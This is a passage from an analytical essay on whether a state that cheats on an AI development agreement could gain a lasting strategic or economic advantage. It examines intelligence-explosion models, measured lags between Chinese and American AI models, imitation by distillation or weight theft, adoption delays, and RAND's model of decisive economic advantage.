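- **Compute for experiments.** Researchers need chips to test their ideas. If experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest models grow, Chan and colleagues conclude from the limited data that software alone couldn't produce an explosion. Nobody yet knows whether they do.
- **Compute for training.** Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only until they outrun the compute available for training. Capability then stalls until somebody builds more data centres. A state cheating on an agreement would find that hard to do in secret.
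- **Work that AI can't speed up.** Suppose that two necessary processes each use half the compute and AI makes one of them free. Overall efficiency only doubles, however clever the AI is. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, in which progress races ahead and then stalls.
- **Data.** AI can learn quickly from its own attempts at coding or mathematics, because a computer can check the answers. In biology, it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments.

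### How many improvements fit into seven months?

Jones's equation treats progress as continuous, but AI improves in steps. Researchers, human or artificial, have to design a model, train it and deploy it before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he thinks earlier work has neglected it.

In the continuous version with r above 1, capability approaches infinity at a finite date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally to happen, but in the model the leader reaches that date first, so any lead, even a single day, eventually becomes an unlimited gap in capability.

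Ord shows that progress can't reach infinity in a finite time if the generation time has a minimum. Only a finite number of generations then fits into any finite period, and each adds a finite amount. Progress can still be faster than exponential, but it can reach infinity only if the generations keep getting shorter quickly enough. If the first took two years, the next one year, the next six months and so on, infinitely many would fit into four years. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that generations can keep shrinking like this.

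Training runs can currently take three months or more. A developer with a seven-month lead would complete two generations of models before its rival automates if each takes three months, or seven if each takes one month. If each generation doubled capability, the leader would improve fourfold in the first case and 128-fold in the second. Chan and colleagues mention a possible way around long training runs, which is to repeatedly improve the same model after its main training, though they don't know how far this can go.

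Ord finds it plausible that an intelligence explosion would have several phases. Growth would speed up as AI takes over the research and each generation takes less time to develop, then continue at a high but steady rate, and finally slow as AI approaches some ceiling. That ceiling could be well below the limits of intelligence, for instance because the training data or the type of algorithm allows no further improvement.

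If two states followed the same path, the gap between them would widen at first, then stay constant in proportion, and then shrink as the leader levelled off and the rival kept climbing. If they had the same upper limit, a leader that waited too long to use its advantage could lose it.

Ord is still concerned about the process, because even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year. He also expects AI-driven research to make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

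### A threshold or a wide gap?

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think advocates of racing imagine that some level of AI will give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over anyone even one level below. They find it more plausible that such an advantage would require a wide gap in AI capability. For example, a state at level 30 might be able to dominate a state at level 15 but not one just behind it.

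The gap in Aschenbrenner's Gulf War example was 20 to 30 years. If a decisive strategic advantage required a gap that large at the old rate of progress, a state with a seven-month lead would have to advance about 34 to 51 times faster than before. At ten times the old rate, it would need a lead of two to three years. AI progress and military progress are different things, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they suggest that a few months would be enough only in a very fast takeoff.

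A short lead would be more useful if one capability, such as a way of disabling the rival's nuclear forces, were enough for a decisive advantage. The leader then wouldn't need to be far ahead in anything else. But a rival on the same path would have that capability seven months later. The leader would risk losing its advantage if it hadn't used the capability by then, which would give it a strong incentive to attack.

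Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are probably right about most uses of AI, where being slightly better brings only a slight advantage. But AI research may have a threshold beyond which each improvement speeds up the next and a small lead grows into a wide gap. According to *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), no particular level of intelligence marks this threshold, because it also depends on how long new systems take to reach the researchers and how quickly research gets harder. Two states with equally good models could therefore be on opposite sides of it.

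The gap also has to be in capabilities that bring power. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. They think narrow abilities are more likely to accelerate in the near term, mainly in fields where computers can check the results, such as software and mathematics. The leader might then be years ahead in programming but only months ahead at running a factory or planning a campaign.

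### The evidence from 2026

AI companies report that they are quickly automating their own research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI wrote over 80% of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research and development with only high-level human supervision, up from 1% in March. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. All these figures are self-reported, and none measures how much faster AI is improving as a result.

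Estimates of AI's effect on productivity vary widely. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain. People may misjudge this effect, however, and a 2025 study found that AI reduced engineers' productivity, though it tested much older systems. GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

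Cunningham and colleagues have made the most careful attempt to turn such numbers into an answer. They ask whether AI is improving research enough for progress to keep accelerating without any more people or chips. In their model, it is if the product of three quantities is greater than 1:

return to research × effect of better AI on research effort × effect of better algorithms on AI capability

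They set r, the return to research, at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, and put the effect of better algorithms on it at about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

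The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. If Anthropic's staff are right that AI now makes them four times as productive, productivity has risen about 9% per point, and the feedback has a little over half the required strength. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would mean only about 4% per point.

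The margin is narrower than it seems, because the 15% threshold assumes that r is 1. With Ho and Whitfill's estimates, the threshold falls to about 13% if r is 1.2 and to about 8%, already below 9%, if r is 1.9. If both the highest estimate of r and the reports from Anthropic's staff were correct, progress could therefore be sustaining its own acceleration today. That would take many generous assumptions, but the 9% is an average since early 2025, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the return has been increasing.

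In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that the growth rate of effective compute, a measure that combines chips and algorithms, would triple by 2029. The median expert gave it a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. In May 2026, Anthropic's Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor autonomously by the end of 2028. The two forecasts don't necessarily conflict, because an AI could build its successor without tripling the pace of progress.

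AI companies hold much of the missing evidence. Cunningham and colleagues want them to publish how they divide their research budgets between people, experiments and AI labour, since almost nothing is known about the share that goes to AI labour. But Ord points out that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a runaway explosion without strong assumptions, because the outcome depends on how returns behave at capability levels nobody has reached.

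## Why might a lead fade before it gives lasting power?

A government that broke an agreement would gain power only if it could put its better AI to use before its rival had something similar. Imitation shortens the time it has to do this, and slow adoption delays the benefit.

People who doubt that AI will bring a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) often mention slow adoption and quick imitation together, but slow adoption protects a rival only if imitation is quicker. Suppose the leader needs three years to adopt a breakthrough fully. If its rival needs five years to copy it, the leader will have finished two years before the rival can start, and slow adoption will only have postponed the rival's defeat. If the rival needs seven months, it will have the same AI more than two years before the leader finishes adopting it.

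The rival then has to adopt the AI too, and slow adoption also delays the rival. If both states adopt steadily and equally fast, the rival stays seven months behind throughout. But the longer adoption takes, the less advantage a seven-month lead gives.

| Time each state needs for full adoption | Largest gap in adoption if the rival starts 7 months late |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 58 percentage points |
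| 3 years | 19 points |
| 10 years | 6 points |

In the first row, the leader has AI in everything when its rival is less than halfway there, and the leader might win a war easily. A six-point difference would be hard to notice.

The rival may also be better at adoption. If the leader needs ten years to adopt the technology and the rival needs nine, the rival overtakes after just under six years, despite starting seven months late. A rival that was worse at adoption would fall further behind, however quickly it copied. These calculations assume that AI stops improving after the breakthrough. If AI-driven research kept accelerating, the seven months between the two states would amount to a growing gap in progress.

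### How a rival catches up

Most companies trying to catch up with the leading American laboratories have far fewer chips. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by Anson Ho. Ho doubts that companies can make up for a shortage of chips by inventing faster than the leaders, since testing new ideas also takes chips, so they mostly have to copy.

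One way to copy the leader is to redo its research. Published papers, gossip, researchers who change jobs and the knowledge that something is possible all help. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), several competitors followed within months, and some used several times less computing power for training.

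Ho doesn't think this is enough to close the gap. A company that knew exactly how to copy a new model on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train its own, and the leader would be making progress in the meantime. MiniMax and Zhipu spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, so they evidently can't just copy a known method. The leaders also copy the followers, particularly when the followers publish their models.

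A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anybody can download the weights of an "open-weight" model. This is the fastest legal way for a capability to spread, but at present it does little to help China catch up. As Epoch AI points out, nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. American laboratories can therefore examine DeepSeek's latest open model in a way that DeepSeek can't examine Claude. American companies do release some open models, but weaker ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came out two days before GPT-5 in August 2025 and scored nine points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

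A company that can't download a rival's model can still send it a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers. This is called distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Ho reports that about 4 billion tokens (fragments of words) were enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model into smaller ones, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

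Distillation works well up to a point. R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, a mathematics competition. A distilled model with nearly as many active parameters scored 72.6%, but one with about a twenty-fifth as many scored only 28.9%. Ho guesses that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold. That helps a lot, but the follower would need a tenfold saving. To reason well across many kinds of task, a model probably also has to learn from its own trial and error, which requires chips.

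The last method is to steal the weights. The standard reference, *Securing AI Model Weights* (a 2024 RAND study by Sella Nevo and colleagues), lists 38 ways to do this and defines five levels of security. According to the study, AI companies would need years of work and government help to reach the highest level, which is meant to withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states.

Hacking has become cheaper since then. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a collection of its findings, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the fixes, at about $1,000 per attack. An AI company therefore can't assume that only a few governments have the skill to attack it. Defenders can use AI too, however, so stealing weights may not have become easier overall.

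A stolen model would be less useful to a state with few chips. If better AI matters mainly because it can do the work of millions of researchers, a state with a tenth of the leader's chips could do only about a tenth as much of that work with the same model. And if the leader was improving its AI every month, the state would have to keep stealing new versions to keep up.

### How far behind are the followers?

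Epoch AI publishes the best-known estimates, based on its Capabilities Index. The most detailed source on hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute. These estimates compare different things, so it is easy to quote the wrong one.

| What is compared | Period | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open and closed models, general ability | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
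| Chinese and American models, general ability | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months | UK AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | UK AISI |
| Open and closed models, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

Epoch AI's data can support a lag of four, six or more than eight months, depending on how the lag is measured. The four-month figure comes from a test that is generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of those samples. If the test instead requires the open model to score higher outright, the lag is six months. The average gap was eight points, about the difference between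 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

For a treaty between the United States and China, the gap between the two countries' models matters more than the gap between open and closed ones. Finke starts from Epoch's figure of seven months when he considers what terms states would accept, and he warns that their incentives may be sensitive to this number. The gap has varied a lot. No Chinese model passed GPT-4 until May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, a level American models had passed by November 2025, so it was at least five months behind.

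The lag also depends on the task. In UK AISI's tests, DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well on 70 short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier. But in a simulated attack on a company's network, V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best hacking models even when it was released. The American standards agency NIST put V4-Pro about eight months behind overall, according to Inc. Russia.

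Some comparisons measure the lead in test scores rather than time. In October 2026, Bloomberg Intelligence reported that the best Chinese models were 3% behind on LiveBench, a general test, down from 15% earlier in the year. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) gives the scores as 81.1 for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash and 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. But near the top of a test, a small difference in scores can represent a lot of progress. DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more marks than Anthropic's, and these scores don't show how many months it will need to catch up.

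### Why the leader may be further ahead than it looks

Epoch AI can test only what companies release, and the leading companies sometimes hold back their best models for safety or commercial reasons. If a leader used a model internally for three months before releasing it, and its rival matched it four months after the release, the true lag would be seven months. The leader could use the model for research during those seven months.

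Followers may also look better on public tests than they are. A forum post, *How far behind are open models*, compares results on public benchmarks and private ones, whose questions developers can't prepare for. It concludes that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. That estimate may be too high, because private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and some of those companies may run them badly.

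Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how general benchmarks can mislead about a lead in a specific capability. In May 2026, Dario Amodei said China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) cited this as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink.

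The British and American governments' testing institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, then examined Kimi K3's hacking ability (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into attacks that take over the target. The best American models succeeded with about 20 of them, and Kimi K3 with none.

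The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, may explain the shortfall. This is plausible because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking requests, so a company copying their answers would find few good examples of hacking. The institutes tested the American models with those safeguards switched off. If this explanation is right, a leader can slow imitation in the areas that matter most to it by refusing to sell answers in those areas.

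Kimi K3 was therefore weaker evidence against Amodei's estimate than the headlines suggested, but open models were also improving quickly. GLM-5.2, the best open model for hacking a month earlier, had reached only step 11 of the same attack. UK AISI declined to predict whether open models would soon match the large jump in hacking ability it saw in two American models in April 2026.

A lag also shows only how long ago the leader was at its rival's current level. A government considering breaking an agreement would want to know how long its rival will take to reach the leader's present level, which depends on how fast the rival improves from here. A rival that is eight points behind and gains 16 points a year needs six months. If a chip shortage slowed it to eight points a year, it would need a year, even with the same scores today. The lag also jumps around from week to week, because scores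 rise in steps as new models come out. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, recommends fitting smooth trend lines to both countries' scores and comparing those instead.

An advantage in chips may widen the gap between the countries. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), although Chinese government funds have also invested heavily. Ho thinks the gap in capability is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. He expects AI-driven research to favour whoever has more chips, so the gap might widen even if the ratio of chips stayed the same. By November, Ahmed was reporting in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) that the Chinese lag could reach nine months because of export controls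 and a crackdown on distillation.

All these figures come from open commercial competition, in which the leaders sell access to their models and the followers study them. A state that broke an agreement in secret wouldn't publish its research or let foreigners use its model. Its rival would first have to discover the breach, and could then catch up only through theft or its own research. The measured lags of four to seven months therefore probably understate how long a state could stay ahead by cheating in secret. But a cap on development would give the weaker side time to reach the cap, so a state that cheated might start with a smaller lead than the United States has today.

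### Why a better model may not bring power quickly

Narayanan and Kapoor, who see AI as a normal technology, expect slow adoption to matter more than imitation. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, "normal" means that AI will change the world by the same route as earlier technologies and meet the same delays. It doesn't mean unimportant, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

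The route has four stages. Invention produces a new method, such as the large language model. Innovation turns the method into a product, such as a code editor with AI built in. In early adoption, individuals start using the product, perhaps to make simple apps. In adaptation, organisations and industries change to take advantage of it. These examples come from Narayanan's slides on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, where he also stresses the big gap between models and products.

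Each stage has its own delays. A model that can do a task most of the time isn't yet a product that people can rely on, and high benchmark scores are weak evidence of how useful it will be. A model may do very well in a law exam, for example, but a lawyer's job involves different tasks. Where mistakes are expensive or deadly, as in medicine, firms and regulators want evidence before they trust a new system, and collecting it takes time. Narayanan and Kapoor think adoption in such fields lags decades behind what the technology can do.

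Electricity is the classic example of slow adaptation. When factories first electrified, they put one large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the same shafts and belts, and productivity barely rose. The gains came decades later, when engineers gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. The economist Paul David used this example in 1990 to explain why computers weren't yet visible in the productivity statistics.

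Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a sudden jump at the end of this process because they distinguish capability from power. An AI that could plan a military campaign better than any general would have no power until it was given access to an army's data and officers carried out its plans. People therefore have a say in how much power a capable system gets. *AGI is not a milestone* (2025), their follow-up to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, argues that there is no threshold of capability at which AI's effects suddenly arrive. On this view, a state that broke a treaty to reach AGI first would still be at the start of a long process of putting it to use.

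This argument is strong for hospitals and law firms but weaker for a government that wants a DSA. Governments and firms deliberately slow adoption with safety tests, liability rules and human approval of decisions, and a government in a hurry could waive many of these for its own agencies. It would have more accidents, but governments have accepted terrible risks in wartime. Other delays can't be waived. A minister can order an army to use AI in its logistics, but the order won't make the army's records accurate or its officers able to tell when the AI is wrong.

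### Ding's historical case

Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) presents evidence that adoption matters more than invention. Ding thinks a technological revolution gives the most economic power to whichever country spreads a general-purpose technology (one with uses throughout the economy) faster and more widely than its rivals. He compares this with the usual explanation, that the country leading the newest industries, such as steel or semiconductors, takes the profits and becomes the leading economy.

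Japan is Ding's strongest example. In the 1980s it led the world in semiconductors and consumer electronics, the industries people expected to matter most in the next era, but it didn't overtake the United States. According to a summary for the technology publisher O'Reilly, the United States kept its lead because it spread computing more widely, especially through software. Ding makes a similar argument about the late nineteenth century, when Germany led in chemicals but the United States was better at spreading machine tools and mass production.

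Ding attributes the difference to "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produce large numbers of competent engineers. A country with a few brilliant laboratories but too few ordinary engineers can invent a technology that another country then profits from. He has also argued that China is worse at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. If so, slow adoption might hold China back more than the United States, and copying American models wouldn't solve the problem.

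Allan Dafoe and Ding extended the argument to military power in *Engines of Power*. They argue that most research on military innovation focuses on particular weapons, such as nuclear bombs and aircraft carriers, and neglects general-purpose technologies. Electricity, their main example, affected almost everything that armed forces did, but the effects came late and often indirectly, through more productive civilian industry. They expect AI to follow a similar pattern, which would favour states with a strong civilian AI industry.

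In Ding's account, the United States was the best at adopting new technologies in the twentieth century. It became the richest and strongest state in the world, but it still couldn't dictate terms to the Soviet Union or China. Even the state that is best at adopting AI might therefore gain only a long economic lead, rather than a decisive strategic advantage. Ding's history covers only three industrial revolutions, though, which is too few to establish a law.

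Nuclear weapons are a counterexample. The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 and used two against Japan the next month, without needing the technology to spread through its economy. Ding's theory doesn't cover this case because a nuclear bomb isn't a general-purpose technology. AI is one, but it might also produce weapons that work as soon as somebody builds them.

### How far has adoption got?

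Individuals have taken up AI faster than organisations have. Caixin Global reports that generative AI has reached 53% of the population, faster than personal computers or the internet did. In US Census Bureau surveys, 18% of American firms were using AI in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. At that pace, about half a percentage point a month, half of firms would be using it by 2031.

Large companies are further along in adopting AI. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, up from 27% a year earlier. But only 37% of companies reported any effect on their earnings, about the same as the year before. Narayanan and Kapoor would predict roughly this pattern, in which companies adopt the tools quickly but wait a long time for the gains.

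These surveys count a firm as an adopter whether one employee uses a chatbot or agents do half the work, so firms could come to use AI much more without the headline figure changing much. The surveys also cover only the AI of 2025 and 2026, and nobody knows how quickly firms would adopt a system that could do a whole job without supervision.

### Could AI speed up its own adoption?

Unlike the electric motor, advanced AI might be able to redesign a workplace around itself. Firms adopting AI today have to connect it to old software, clean up their data and teach their staff to use it, but a sufficiently capable AI could do much of this itself. If it could also take over a job the way a new employee does, with an email account and colleagues to learn from, the firm would hardly need to reorganise. The AI Futures Project has this sort of AI in mind when it denies that advanced AI would spread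 slowly.

This reply is probably right about office work. Historical delays in adoption came largely from a shortage of people who knew how to use the new technology, and an AI that could supply that knowledge would remove the shortage. The reply is weaker where delays have other causes. A shipyard can't build warships faster than its docks and steel supply allow, however good its planning is. Chips could also run short, since running AI throughout an economy takes huge numbers of them. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a May 2026 estimate that demand for AI output was growing much faster than the capacity to supply it.

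A state seeking a DSA could also ignore most of the economy and apply its AI to a few military uses. Hacking is the clearest example because it requires little adoption. In UK AISI's tests, a full attempt at the 32-step attack cost about $85 with one of Anthropic's models and roughly $1 with DeepSeek's. A small unit in an intelligence agency could run thousands of such attacks without the army having to retrain. Real targets would be harder because the simulated network had no active defenders, but a better model would also help against defended networks.

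A few military uses would also suit a state that was cheating in secret, because a hidden weapons laboratory or hacking unit could use the new AI without the other side noticing. The state couldn't spread the AI through thousands of firms unnoticed, so it would have to wait for the broader economic benefits until it was ready to break the agreement openly.

For such a state, slow adoption would offer its rival little protection, and how long the lead lasted would depend almost entirely on how quickly the rival could imitate it. The state might have its advantage to itself for only four to seven months, or perhaps a year or more if it kept its methods secret. Attacks also show the rival's researchers what the new AI can do, and once defenders find out how an intruder got in, they can close the hole and look for others like it.

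A quick military use of AI would bring a decisive strategic advantage only if it did something the rival couldn't undo after catching up, such as destroying its nuclear forces. In seven months, a state could cause enormous damage in other ways, for instance by shutting down electricity grids or stealing most of its rival's secrets. But countries have recovered from worse, and by the time the rival recovered, it would have the same tools and a strong wish for revenge.

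## Could an economic lead grow until rivals can no longer compete?

A rival that copies the leader's model within seven months still lacks the leader's data centres, factories and income. If better AI makes the leader richer, and the leader spends the money on more chips, its economic lead might keep growing even while the two countries' models stay about equally capable.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, RAND economist Sytsma (2026) models a lead that economic feedback widens until the follower can no longer restore the balance. Such a lead, called a decisive economic advantage (DEA), is weaker than a DSA because its holder may be unable to force anybody to do anything, and a big enough shock could end it. But a DEA can start from a modest lead, without a dramatic breakthrough.

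### Three gaps that feed one another

The model follows a leader and a follower after the arrival of AI that can do any job a person can. It tracks three gaps between them:

- x, the technology gap, is how much more productive the leader's methods make each unit of labour.
- z, the deployment gap, is how much more labour per person the leader has, counting people and AI together.
- h, the hardware gap, is how much more capacity the leader has for running AI.

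Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two sides are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change as follows:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·(z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The first term in each line is the leader's head start, which lasts between 3 and 24 months and then fades. The λ terms are each gap's effect on itself. A negative λ means the gap closes by itself, because the follower copies and catches up. A positive λx means better technology speeds up the leader's further progress, which is an intelligence explosion. (These symbols have nothing to do with the λ and β in Jones's equation for research.)

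The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect each other. Wider use of AI produces experience that improves the technology (β), and better technology encourages wider use (ρ). A richer leader buys more hardware (μ). The τ term applies only when the leader wants to use more AI than its hardware allows. The hardware shortage then limits deployment, and what the leader learns depends on h instead of z.

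The last piece is y, the gap in income per person:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Here k is the gap in ordinary capital, such as buildings and machines, and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. Suppose the leader has 20% better technology and 50% more labour, making it 1.8 times as productive. Its income per person is only 51% higher at first, but 80% higher once investors have built enough factories to match the extra labour.

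### When does the gap widen?

If hardware is plentiful, an early lead fades in the model only if two conditions hold. The sum λx + λz must be negative, which means the gaps tend to close by themselves, and the product λx·λz must exceed β·ρ, which means catching up is stronger than the loop between technology and deployment.

In one of RAND's illustrative cases, the "scaling wall", AI progress stalls and followers catch up quickly. In another, the "development flywheel", followers catch up nearly as quickly, but AI improves greatly with use.

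| | Scaling wall | Development flywheel |
|---|---|---|
| Technology gap's effect on itself (λx) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Deployment gap's effect on itself (λz) | −0.25 | −0.2 |
| Deployment's effect on technology (β) | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| Technology's effect on deployment (ρ) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| λx·λz | 0.0625 | 0.04 |
| β·ρ | 0.005 | 0.81 |
| Result | The gap closes | The gap widens |

In the scaling wall scenario, the lead eventually halves about every four years. In the flywheel scenario, the ratio of the leader's technology and deployment to its rival's is squared every year. A leader that starts with 1.1 times as much of each has 1.21 times as much after one year, about twice as much after three, and 21 times as much after five.

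That could happen only if the leader never ran short of chips or electricity. If hardware is the limit, the lead grows more slowly, as income buys hardware, hardware allows more deployment, and deployment improves the technology. If capital also adjusts quickly, the lead still widens when β·μ is greater than λx·(λh + μ). The flywheel case easily meets this condition, at 0.09 against 0.02, but the logarithm of the lead now takes four and a half years to double. A chip shortage therefore slows the leader but may not save the follower, which has less money to buy chips.

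An intelligence explosion does not require these loops. In the simulations, λz is always negative, so whenever λx is positive, their product is negative and the model fails the second test.

### What the simulations found

Because nobody knows the true values of most of these parameters, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. In about 20% of the runs, the system was stable and early leads would fade. The table shows how many runs reached a hundredfold gap in income per person within 20 years.

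| Length of the head start | Capital adjusts quickly | Capital adjusts slowly |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

A hundredfold gap in income per person would be about four times as large as today's gap between Britain and Mali. Income per person in Britain was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, according to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, a forum post. To open a hundredfold gap in 20 years, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. If the two then had equal populations and the leader spent a tenth of its income on AI hardware, its hardware spending each year would be ten times the follower's entire output.

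In the other diverging runs, the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. Sytsma counts these as DEAs too, because the gap was still growing, but few governments would risk a treaty for a lead that small.

Making the head start eight times longer raises the share of runs with a hundredfold gap by less than 20 percentage points and hardly changes the share in which leads fade. In this model, a state that broke an agreement to gain a few extra months would be gambling mostly on what kind of economy AI creates, which the breach can't change.

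Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% included an intelligence explosion. They took about ten years on average. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma's blog post on the RAND study, adds that some took only three years, and that the median without an explosion was about 14.5 years. Almost all the runs without an explosion reached the gap through the hardware loop. Only two of the 4,000 runs reached it through the development flywheel alone.

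### Why these percentages aren't probabilities

Sytsma says the study isn't a forecast, so the table's results don't mean there is a roughly even chance that AI will produce an overwhelming economic power. This follows from how the study draws its numbers.

The most important parameter, λx, can take any value from −0.30 to 0.50 with equal probability. Values above zero produce an intelligence explosion and make up 62.5% of that range, so about 62.5% of the runs should include one. That percentage comes from the chosen range, not from evidence about how likely an explosion is.

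RAND's counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the runs should have included an explosion, and 1,942 of those (78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 (about 5%) did. So someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 10% chance should expect a hundredfold gap about 13% of the time, rising to about 42% for someone who gives it a 50% chance. These figures still assume that AI can already do every job and that the rest of the model is right.

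The top of the range, 0.5, is also questionable. Sytsma derives it from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, assuming that half of software progress matters to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader. The result is the leader's extra growth per year. But the model uses this number as λx, which it multiplies by the existing gap to get the extra growth. λx equals the extra growth only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's. As the gap widens beyond that point, the model keeps increasing the leader's growth advantage, which the estimate doesn't support.

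β and ρ run from 0 to 1 because nobody has measured either of them. That choice also favours divergence. If hardware never ran short, these draws alone would make the gap widen in about 86% of the runs without an explosion. In the published results, fewer than half of those runs diverged, presumably because hardware shortages held the rest back.

The loop between use and quality may be weak today. In the interview *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet, 2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman compares AI with earlier internet businesses. People had to join Facebook because their friends were on it, but one person can use ChatGPT while another uses Claude, and switching is easy. He doubts that AI companies can take most of the market as Google and Meta did. Companies may still learn a lot from their users, but a leader can't count on keeping that advantage when its customers can leave so easily.

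### Could the follower stop it?

Sytsma also tests two policies the follower could adopt once the leader is five times as rich per person. The more effective one, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and makes it harder to turn income into new hardware. In its strongest form, it prevents a hundredfold gap in 92.8% of the cases without an intelligence explosion but in only 11.5% of the cases with one. The other policy keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At best, it prevents such a gap in 19% of the cases without an explosion and fewer than 1% of the cases with one.

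The 11.5% is less informative than it looks because it depends on an assumption about how much denial reduces λx. Strong denial subtracts 0.06, while an intelligence explosion can have a λx of up to 0.5, so denial can stop the explosion in only about an eighth of that range. The result shows that weak measures don't stop strong explosions, but nobody knows how much a real policy would reduce λx.

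It is also unclear how a country with a fifth of the leader's income per person could deny the leader anything. The United States, today's leader, restricts China's access to chips. To do the same, a follower would need to control something the leader couldn't buy elsewhere.

Strong denial prevents about a quarter of the hundredfold gaps in explosion cases if the follower starts early enough, but an accelerating lead doesn't look very threatening at first. Suppose the logarithm of the gap grows by 30% a year and the leader starts 13% ahead. The leader takes nearly six years to become twice as rich as the follower, just under three more to become five times as rich, and another three and a half to become a hundred times as rich. For almost half of those 12 years, the follower's government could reasonably see this as an ordinary economic rivalry.

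### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, both physical and mental, so an economy can add AI workers as fast as it can build and run them. If some jobs still need people, those jobs limit how much extra AI can contribute. For example, when AI supplies as much effective labour as people do, 10% more AI adds only about 5% to total effective labour. Sytsma shows that a DEA is still possible if AI is an imperfect substitute, but it might take longer. A state that broke an agreement to develop such AI would also have to wait until the AI could do all this work before the ten years began.

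Catching up may also become easier as the gap widens, because there is more to copy. The model leaves this out, and Sytsma acknowledges that including it would make many of the runaway gaps level off at some large but finite size.

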